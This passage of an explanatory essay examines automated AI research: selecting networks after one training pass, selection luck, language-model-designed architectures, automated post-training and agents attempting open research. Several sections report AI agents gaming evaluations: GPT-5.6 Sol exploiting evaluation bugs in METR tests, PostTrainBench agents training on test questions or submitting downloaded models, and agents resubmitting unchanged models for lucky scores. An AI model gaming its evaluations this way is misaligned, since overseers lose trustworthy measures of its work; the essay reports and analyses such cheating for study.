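Khalid and colleagues instead measure accuracy after one pass over the training data, which directly measures learning on the task. A network whose accuracy stays near 10% on ten kinds of object has probably failed to learn, and a training-free proxy could easily miss that.

The best evidence for one-pass selection comes from Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*. They simulated a search through 200 combinations of settings on each of 17 datasets. Their simplest method trained every network for one pass and then trained the best three for 100. This took 500 passes, compared with 20,000 for training every network fully. The final network was usually about as good as the one found by full training, though the difference was statistically significant on at least four datasets. More elaborate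 methods of stopping early, including two that extrapolate a network's progress, added little or nothing.

That result gives the Würzburg method only limited support. Egele and colleagues studied only fully connected networks, an older and simpler type than the ones used for photographs. On some of their datasets, about 80% of the candidates did worse than always giving the same answer, and such bad candidates are easy to discard. Most importantly, Egele and colleagues use the first pass to choose a shortlist, which they then train fully, whereas in the 22-cycle experiment the one-pass score alone determined which networks the language model would learn from. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the ranking of their networks after one pass holds after full training. They reject training-free proxies because of their limited correlations, but they give no correlation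 for the measurement they prefer.

One pass gives the wrong answer when one network overtakes another later in training. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, examined nine sets of image classifiers and found that rankings kept changing during training. Picking the current leader lost little accuracy in sets where final accuracies varied by less than a percentage point, because a mistaken choice was nearly as good. It lost more in sets with a wide spread, including one where the standard deviation was 22.8 points. Predicting final accuracy from the networks' weights avoided almost all of that loss, but the predictor had to be trained on networks that were already fully trained.

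Early elimination can fail badly when learning curves often cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested a method that repeatedly drops the weaker candidates, using curves that track the amount of training data instead of the number of passes. Among learners whose curves often crossed, a search that started from 16 examples missed both the best and the second-best learner in about 80% of cases. Starting from 59 examples made the choice considerably more reliable. Early rankings may be more stable when the differences between candidates are large. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), three training strategies ranked the same after one pass as after ten in five of six architectures. But the three were the best, the worst and one picked at random, so they were easy to rank.

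A captioning network from *LEMUR 2* learned slowly. Captioning networks there are scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their wording matches captions written by people. After three passes, the best generated network scored 0.119, compared with 0.325 for a design by people. The laboratory later trained its strongest generated configuration for 50 passes, and it reached 0.317. A pipeline that required a score of, say, 0.2 after one pass would almost certainly have rejected it. A fairer comparison would also give the human design 50 passes, but rejecting the generated network would still have been a mistake for anyone who needed a working captioner.

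Brief training also reveals bugs poorly, because a faulty network may still learn, just less well. *Deep4ge* (2026) trained software to recognise faulty networks from their training records. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.227 when given the whole record and between 0.14 and 0.19 when given the record of a single pass.

### The luckiest of a thousand

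Full training removes the need to predict, but the measurement at the end still contains luck. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If a network would get 90% of all such images right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose that a pipeline produces 1,000 networks, all with a true accuracy of exactly 90%. If their errors were independent, the highest of the 1,000 measurements would lie on average 3.24 standard errors above the truth. The winner would appear to be 91.0% accurate, a gain of about one point that consists entirely of luck. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates: it is about 0.75 points for 100 and 1.2 for 10,000.

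In practice the gain is smaller, because all the networks are tested on the same photographs. Most networks get the blurred or ambiguous ones wrong and nearly all get the easy ones right, so an unusually hard set lowers every score and gives no network an advantage. If *r* is the correlation between the measurement errors of any two networks, the winner's expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, it falls from about 1.0 point to 0.7. Networks that are small variations on one design make many of the same mistakes, so *r* may be higher for them.

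As with the small classifier, the remedy is an unused test set. Measuring the winner on it still gives a standard error of 0.3 points, but the result is as likely to be too low as too high. Egele and colleagues set aside between 10% and 20% of their data for this purpose. A test set works only once, because if the pipeline acts on the result, the test set becomes part of the selection.

Luck of this kind can't explain the main result of the 22-cycle experiment, a 21-point rise in mean accuracy, because selecting the best network doesn't raise the mean. It matters when a pipeline ranks a new network first because of a half-point difference. Testing on fresh data also evaluates only one set of trained weights. Showing that the architecture is better would require training it several times from different random starting weights, as Jeong and colleagues did for six of their tasks.

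### High scores without the intended skill

A closed loop repeats whatever raised the score. Suppose some of the validation photographs are also in the training set by mistake. Networks that memorise photographs would score unusually well. The pipeline would keep them, use them as examples and fine-tune the language model to write more of them. Validation accuracy would rise from cycle to cycle while the networks became no better at recognising new photographs.

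Even without such a mistake, it may be unclear whether a score reflects the architecture or the training method. In the Würzburg pipelines, each generated program contains its own training function as well as the network. Some captioning programs in *LEMUR 2* changed the learning rate during training, and the software kept these changes, so part of a score could come from the training method. The laboratory judged the effect modest.

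Khalid and colleagues describe one accepted network as a single layer of 32 filters, followed by averaging and an output layer, which would come to about 1,300 weights. It scored 58.1% after one pass, although they say ordinary networks with three layers of filters typically score 35% to 45% under the same conditions. The description may be incomplete, or the measurement may be wrong. A researcher would probably investigate before accepting the network, but a pipeline with a 40% threshold accepts it immediately.

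AI agents can raise scores in more deliberate-looking ways, because they take many actions and can affect the environment that evaluates them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day or more, then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

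The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore behind it under the strict rule and far ahead under the lenient one. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

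Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice if the aim is to measure honest work, but the strict figure may be too low, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success, which would raise the figure. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and further test results shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

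An unattended pipeline would have recorded whichever of these figures its scoring rule produced. Once people know about a form of cheating, they can write a better rule and have software apply it to every candidate, but forms that nobody has anticipated are harder to catch.

### Data, harm and the choice of metric

None of the checks in the sequence shows whether the data suit the purpose. If every photograph of a ship in the collection shows open water, a network may learn to recognise water instead of ships. A test set drawn from the same collection has the same flaw, so the network will pass. Someone has to notice that ships in dry dock are missing. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because a network that reproduces them scores higher.

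An average can also hide harmful behaviour. Suppose a network for classifying faces is 95% accurate overall, and one group of people makes up a tenth of the photographs. The network could be 97.8% accurate for everyone else and only 70% for that group. Software could measure accuracy for each group, but only if a person had decided which groups to compare and recorded who belonged to them. The generated code can be harmful too. Khalid and colleagues ran their generated code in isolation and note that any real-world use would require a thorough security review, which their pipeline did not include.

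Finally, the metric may be the wrong one. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally. If 1% of medical scans show a tumour, a network that never reports one is 99% accurate. It runs, it would score 99% after a single pass, and it would score about as well on fresh scans from the same hospital. A pipeline that selected for accuracy would keep it, and might well rank it above a network that found most of the tumours but raised a few false alarms.

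## Systems that learn from their own results and run whole research projects

A pipeline can run unattended for weeks without improving. Whether it improves depends on how it uses its measurements. People use terms such as "closed loop" and "self-improving" for at least four different arrangements.

| Loop | What changes between rounds | For the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | Only the record of the best network so far | Software draws 1,000 networks at random and keeps the top scorer |
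| Learning from results | The information the generator receives | Each prompt includes earlier networks and their accuracies |
| Improving the generator | The generator itself | Software fine-tunes the language model on networks that scored well |
| Producing a successor | The whole system | The language model trains a better language model, which takes over the design work and later trains its own replacement |

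The average quality of new candidates is better evidence of which of these is happening than the best score so far, which rises in all of them. Suppose a generator never changes, and its networks have accuracies that average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the first ten will still be at about 58%, and the best of the first thousand at about 66%.

### Fine-tuning a generator on its own networks

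The 22-cycle experiment by Khalid and colleagues belongs in the third row of the table. They started with 109,913 records from LEMUR, the public collection of networks. Removing near-copies left 1,065, of which 849 were complete enough to use. Each of the 849 became two training examples, one answering a request for a classifier of handwritten digits and the other a request for a classifier of colour photographs, for a total of 1,698.

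In each cycle, the software fine-tuned a language model on the examples, had it write new networks, and trained each working network for a single pass through the data. Networks that reached 40% accuracy and were not near-copies joined the examples for the next cycle. By the end there were 2,153 examples, 455 of which the model had written. The prompt and sampling settings stayed the same throughout, so any change in the output had to come from the growing set of examples.

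The share of programs that ran was no higher at the end than at the start, but the networks that ran were better. One of the 22 from the first cycle exceeded 40% accuracy, compared with 93% of those from the last. (The paper's headline figure for the first cycle is 2.0%, but elsewhere it gives 4.5%, which matches one in 22.) Mean accuracy also rose when the laboratory repeated the experiment on other data, from 9.0% to 20.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.0% to 70.5% on photographs of house numbers.

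Khalid and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the novelty filter, accuracy barely changed but the number of distinct networks fell from 455 to 220. Without the 40% threshold, mean accuracy over the whole run fell from 42.3% to 38.5%. Without repeated fine-tuning, the system found only one new network. The figures for this last version match those of the first cycle, so the comparison seems to be between 22 working networks and the output of 22 cycles, which makes the difference less striking. The number of new networks per cycle is also weak evidence that the generator improved, since from cycle 11 onwards the software adjusted the number of attempts to get at least 30. Mean accuracy doesn't depend on the number of attempts, and it is good evidence of improvement.

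The gains levelled off after about cycle 18, which the paper links to the narrowing that can occur when a model trains on its own output.

### Designing language models

A search for language-model designs comes closer to producing a successor, because the generator is itself a language model. It is also harder, because even a small language model is expensive to train and some bugs produce excellent scores. For example, if a faulty design lets the network see later words, it can copy the word it is supposed to predict.

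*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system built at the Allen Institute for AI to design blocks, the sections of network that a language model repeats many times. One LLM proposes a change to an earlier design, drawing on a library of 297 papers that people assembled, and a second LLM reviews and scores the proposal. Other LLMs plan and write the code for accepted proposals. A checker then confirms, among other things, that the block runs, that its output at each word doesn't depend on later words, and that its loss falls during training on a small body of text.

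Genesys writes a block one unit at a time and checks each unit before going on. If a block has ten units and the LLM gets each one right 80% of the time, a block written in one go would work about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The LLM would need about 9.3 attempts on average, or 93 units of code, to produce a working block. If it checks each unit and rewrites the ones that fail, it needs 12.5 units on average. Cheng and colleagues report that their method raised the rate of successful designs by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting.

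Genesys produced 1,162 designs and put 1,062 through training. The paper calls these 1,062 "verified", meaning that software trained and measured them, regardless of how well they performed. Genesys tried many designs at 14 million weights and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. The best ones beat comparable versions of GPT-2 and Mamba2, both designed by people, on six of nine common benchmarks. Genesys learns from its results by using earlier designs and their scores to guide later proposals. Cheng and colleagues report that the quality of new designs rose over time, although the LLMs doing the designing stayed the same.

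A similar system, ASI-Arch, drew attention in July 2025 mostly for its claims. The first version of the paper announced an "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that beat the world's best Go players, and called the system the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), has a plainer title and abstract and reports 105 "state-of-the-art" designs.

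ASI-Arch searches for new linear-attention designs. A standard language model compares every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design. Xu and colleagues scaled about 150 of these up to 340 million weights, where 105 qualified as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion.

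| Design (1.3 billion weights) | Mean accuracy, 8 tests used in the search | Mean accuracy, 6 new tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest of the five | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

In the paper's main result, the best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. But the best design's lead was 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. One of the five finalists did worse overall than Mamba2.

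Differences this small may also be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet in the same comparison, mostly because of one test of yes-or-no questions. The results give one figure per model, with no margin of error, and the best design was the top scorer in a very long selection process.

The comparison also gives every design the same amount of text, not the same computing time. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, which might have closed the gap.

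Xu and colleagues report that the number of state-of-the-art designs ASI-Arch produced grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they present this as evidence that breakthroughs scale with computing power. A generator that learned nothing would produce the same straight line, since a constant share of its designs would meet a fixed standard. If the system were getting better at designing, the line should bend upwards. ASI-Arch is built to learn from its results, which it feeds back into its prompts, but this graph doesn't show that the learning helped.

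An LLM also classified where the ideas came from. In the 105 best designs, it traced 48.6% to the literature, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. The share from original invention was higher, at 10.4%, in the designs that failed to make the list. Relying on known ideas is sensible for anyone who wants a better network, but it fits poorly with the early talk of superintelligence.

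Later projects have extended the approach. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs and also applies the method to training data and training algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a search that needed only 63 evaluations and reports that the winning design remained effective at about 1.3 billion weights.

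### Post-training models

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on huge amounts of text produces a base model that can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. Post-training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to turn it into a useful one. Because post-training needs far less computation than pre-training, it is a natural stage at which to automate work on larger models.

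*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights for a public competition in logic puzzles. Each round used eight identical agents. One reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, for example to the mix of training data. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the instructions for the next round. After four rounds over several weeks, the model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the top human entry. On 1 June 2026, the system's entry ranked eighth among about 4,000.

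The agents judged their models by an internal score, but in later rounds it stopped tracking the competition score. They raised the internal score to record highs of 0.93 to 0.94, and accuracy on equation puzzles, a weak area, rose from about 0.65 to 0.82, yet the competition score stayed the same. The meta agent then revised its instructions to look for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the competition score. Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery, a step beyond optimisation.

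The change of course was useful, but people had helped bring it about. They had given the meta agent fixed rules to treat the competition leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. They had also written and tested the whole starting set-up, after an earlier arrangement with specialised agents failed. The paper calls 0.86 a "held-out" score, but the system read the public leaderboard between rounds, so the leaderboard served as a validation set. A fresh set of puzzles might give a slightly lower score.

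This system also learned from its results. The instructions improved while the agents stayed the same, and the puzzle-solving model did not take over the agents' work. Shi and colleagues also ran the loop on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there were no human entries to compare against, so those runs show only that the loop can operate at that size.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose agents can do this kind of work without a purpose-built system around them. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics card. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers had post-trained. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

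Agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three base models separately, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the March average. One of the three, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 4.5% before any post-training, and its developer's own post-trained version scored 44.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap. Its version did better than the developer's at calling software functions in the right format (93.5% against 84.0%), but much worse on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests (13.6% against 49.2%).

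The agents in these tests start each task with the same abilities. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) aims to change that by generating large numbers of post-training tasks and training a model on records of agents attempting them. This would improve the system that produces new models. The process would begin to produce successors if the resulting model could post-train a better version of itself, and that version could do the same.

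### Two research questions without a score

In all of these systems, the software receives a score after each attempt and tries to raise it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents perform without such a score, as is the case in much research.

Earlier projects, including The AI Scientist, had submitted machine-written papers to blind peer review, but reviews are erratic. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way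 to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty graphics-card set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. That happened once, because of a bug in the software around the agent, which the researchers patched. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

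Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early thinking, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into difficulty. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were weak and fell back on less interesting claims. After a few failed attempts, one claimed that no method of that type could work.

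More time would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it. This agent found better data, but it used up its model budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, so the failures weren't limited to one company's model. However, the study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

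### Ten problems with a score

The same month, an Anthropic study got a much better result with the same model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others.

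The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. The software disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

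In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained models in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

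Monitoring software flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most were resubmissions of an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

The study also compares the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down one idea and could not see results or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all the ideas were equally good, the best of 150 noisy scores would look better than the best of four or five. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

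But the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. Their first proposals were evidently not better than that idea, so their advantage seems to have come from trial and error, which the people weren't allowed. The agents did cost less, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with the $150 the study paid its researchers.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct the same ten behaviours in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest example here to an AI system producing its successor, but Sonnet 5 contributed only one part of one stage of development. Anthropic had already built the more capable model and given it some initial training on good behaviour.

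### What separates the two outcomes

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question in a publishable paper | Reduce a specified behaviour in a small model |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Feedback | Written criticism from AI reviewers | A score after each half-hour training run |
| Standard | Acceptance at a leading conference | Improvement over the untrained model |
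| Result | Both papers rejected | All ten behaviours reduced |

Both studies used the same model, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. The most obvious explanation is ease of scoring. An agent that receives a reliable score every half hour can make poor choices, drop them and still get a good result. If it learns only that its paper is a "weak reject", it has to work out how to improve the paper, and the agents in Princeton's study were bad at that.

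The studies also differed in ways other than scoring. A conference paper has to contain something new, whereas the Anthropic agents could adapt published methods and mostly did. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. Their standard was also lower, because beating an untrained model is easier than impressing an expert who has spent months on the same question. Neither study gave agents the same question with and without a numerical score, which would be needed to isolate the effect of scoring.

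A score also has to measure the right thing. In the Anthropic study, people took care of this by choosing the behaviours, selecting and testing the benchmarks, and keeping one benchmark hidden. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about tasks for which nobody can do this well. It argues that automated research on such tasks could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. By contrast, the failed papers in the Kirgis study were easy to recognise as failures.

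### Whether the remaining steps can be automated

People's remaining work in these projects is mostly choosing the problem, deciding what would count as success and judging whether a result means anything. Participants at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go, and experiments since then have given some support to both sides.

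People who expect the remaining steps to be automated can point out that most of the collaborators surveyed for the Kirgis study were too pessimistic about engineering. They can also cite cases where human guidance made no difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. When Xu and colleagues replaced their hand-made summary of the literature with one compiled by GPT-5.5, the search went at least as well.

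The objection is that all this guidance concerned how to raise a score that people had already defined, so it tells us little about whether an AI system could pick the right thing to measure. One possible reply is that judgement can be trained like any other skill, given a reliable judge. An AI reviewer that can tell good research from bad could supply the missing score. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study rejected two bad papers, but the study included no good ones, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised one. Testing them on strong unpublished papers written by people would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out.

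People also disagree about how much the remaining steps matter. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, seven for engineering and three for choosing experiments and interpreting them. If AI did the engineering instantly, the project would still take three weeks, so research would go at most 3.3 times faster. But fast engineering can partly replace good judgement, because a team that can test 150 ideas has less need to pick the right one in advance.

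How far that substitution can go depends on how much time and computing each trial takes. The Anthropic agents' trials took half an hour on one graphics card, so the agents could be wrong most of the time. Amazon's system, working with 30 billion weights, had seven experimental agents in each of four rounds, and a full training run of a frontier model leaves far less room for mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, developers may not often need the open-ended research at which their agents failed.

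## What counts as human involvement

Human involvement is any contribution people make to how a model turns out. Builders of automated systems often say, usually correctly, that nobody intervened while the system ran, but people can also affect a network long before a run starts and after it ends. The four main kinds of involvement happen at different times.

- Specifying comes before the run. For the image classifier, people choose the ten kinds of object, collect and label the photographs, make accuracy the measure of success, define the search space and limit the computing time.
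- Intervening happens during the run, when a person changes its course. Someone might notice that every candidate fails with the same error and rewrite the prompt.
- Selecting comes after the run, when someone looks through the finished networks and picks one.
- Authorising means permitting the use of that network, for example in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

"Without human intervention" means only that nobody intervenes while the software is running. The phrase would still be accurate if a team spent a year on its data and prompts, left the software running for a weekend, and then picked the best of 500 networks by hand.

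### From "nobody acted" to "made without people"

It is easy to draw a stronger conclusion from the same fact. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Nobody acted during the run.
2. The run produced the network.
3. If nobody acts during the process that produces a thing, people have no part in making it.
4. So people had no part in making the network.

Logs can confirm the first two premises. The third usually goes unstated, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

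A photograph taken with a timer shows that the third premise is false. The photographer puts the camera on a tripod, frames a lake, focuses, sets the timer and walks into the picture. Nobody touches the camera when the shutter opens, but the photographer had already decided almost everything about the photograph.

Unpredictability makes the human contribution less specific but doesn't remove it. The photographer knew what the picture would look like, whereas the owner of a pipeline doesn't know which network it will produce. But the owner of a camera triggered by passing animals can't predict which animal will appear either, and still affects the result a great deal by placing the camera next to a badger sett.

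Acting during a run doesn't guarantee any influence on the design either. Suppose a pipeline crashes after 400 of 1,000 candidates because the disk is full. The owner deletes old files and restarts the software from its last saved state. If that state includes the random-number generator, the remaining 600 candidates could be exactly the ones an uninterrupted run would have produced. The owner's action then affected whether the run finished, but not which networks it selected. An owner who also lowered the accuracy threshold before restarting would have changed the outcome, but the two cases might look nearly the same in a log that only counted human actions.

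### "People are always involved"

The opposite claim is that people are always involved, because people wrote the software. This is hard to refute, because even if an AI system wrote the software, people wrote the programs that trained that system, or wrote an earlier system that did.

The claim applies equally to every system, whether a researcher designs each layer by hand, a program searches 299,584 architectures, or an imagined AI system designs ten generations of successors unsupervised. It therefore wouldn't help a regulator decide which of the three to inspect. It would also remain true if a company dismissed all its researchers. The claim may be a useful reminder that somebody is responsible for a system, but it doesn't identify who that is or what they are responsible for.

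### Replacing a contribution with a default

A more useful approach is to ask how much a particular contribution mattered. Take one thing that people contributed, replace it with a default that requires no judgement, keep everything else the same and run the process again:

effect of the contribution = result with the contribution − result with the default

The default that replaces a person's decision might be a random choice, a standard setting or an automatic yes. Suppose the image classifier reaches 70% accuracy with a learning rate that an expert chose and 69.5% with the programming library's standard one. The expert's choice added half a percentage point. If random labels replaced the human ones in the training data, accuracy on correctly labelled photographs would fall to about 10%, so the human labels added about 60 percentage points.

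The same test can measure the software's contribution. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing every search method with two baselines: random sampling, which picks one architecture from the search space without evaluating it, and random search, which evaluates many and keeps the best. If a method barely beats random sampling, its good results must come mostly from the search space and the way the networks are trained.

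### Older searches compared with chance

Two studies from 2019 applied this kind of test to the best-known architecture searches of the time. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) replaced the search strategy of DARTS with random choice, but kept its search space and also used weight sharing. They tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better in both rows.

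| | DARTS, as published | Random search, main result | Random search, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average error | 2.76% | 2.85% | 2.92% (mean of six runs) |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 55.7 | 55.5 | 56.5 (second run) |

Random search nearly matched DARTS on photographs and slightly beat it on text, but it did less well when repeated. On text, the gap between its two runs was five times the gap between the better run and DARTS, so a single run could not establish which method was better.

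Random search also needed human help. In an intermediate comparison, its networks averaged 3.45% error on CIFAR-10 with settings taken from DARTS. Li and Talwalkar then lowered the average to 3.03% by adjusting settings such as the length of training and the size of the shared network, compared with 2.94% for their own rerun of DARTS. Some of that improvement came from extra computation, since the adjusted version trained its shared weights for three times as long and evaluated five times as many candidate networks.

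In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) used random sampling as a stricter baseline. They compared the networks that eight search methods found on five sets of photographs with random networks from the same search space, trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the search did worse than random sampling. Each average covered only eight networks, so some of the small differences may be noise, but a useful search method should have beaten random sampling more consistently.

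Yang and colleagues found that the best search method improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.69 percentage points, while changing how the randomly chosen networks were trained moved accuracy by more than three points. They also fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, and the worst network reached 96.18%. When they replaced the space's list of operations with a deliberately clumsier one, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the larger structure, which people had designed, mattered more than the operations the software selected. They asked why researchers put so much expert knowledge into the pipeline if the aim was to find networks without human intervention.

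However, not all of the three points came from human judgement. The improved training partly consisted of training wider networks for longer. It also included AutoAugment, a set of rules that an earlier automated search had produced for distorting training pictures.

Since then, language models have taken over some of this expert work. Jeong and colleagues built AgentNAS, in which a language model writes the search space. They ran 160 trials of random search in that space and compared the results with published results for 1,000 random trials in einspace, a much broader space defined by people. On CIFARTile, a puzzle made from groups of four small photographs, error was 11.3% in the language model's space and 69.1% in einspace. The comparison is biased towards AgentNAS, because the language model had already used up to 160 trials to find a good network to build the space around. Still, the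 search space matters as much as it did in 2019, and a person no longer has to write it.

The language model's choice of training settings also matters. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their finished networks with einspace's fixed training method, error rose from 8.5% to 18.0% on CIFARTile and from 38.7% to 58.8% on the task with images projected onto a sphere, though it fell slightly on the chess task. In the older studies, people had much of their influence through choosing these settings. The choice still has large effects, but here software made it, while people still set the tasks and the measures of success.

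### When the test misleads

When two contributions can compensate for each other, replacing them one at a time can hide their importance. Suppose a pipeline with an expert's search space and an elaborate search method reaches 97% accuracy. It reaches 96.5% when random choice replaces the search method, and 96% when a crude space replaces the expert's, because a good search can find the few decent networks in the crude space. With both replacements, it reaches 60%. Separate tests would suggest that the search method adds half a percentage point and the expert's space adds one, although together they add 37.

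Some contributions also have no sensible default. Without a goal there is nothing to run, and replacing "sort photographs of animals and vehicles" with "recognise handwriting" produces a different product, whose accuracy can't be compared with the first one's. The test works best for choices about how to reach a goal, and is little help in assessing the choice of the goal itself, which is often the most important decision.

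### Searching from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* is the best candidate for a search that doesn't depend on human input. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wanted software to discover whole learning algorithms, including the training procedure, without starting from ready-made layers. Each algorithm was a short program that read and wrote numbers in a small memory. The main search started with empty programs and used evolution to improve them, for example by inserting random instructions.

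The search found techniques that had taken researchers decades to develop. In one experiment, it rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network should change. In another, the best evolved program distinguished between pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network designed by people.

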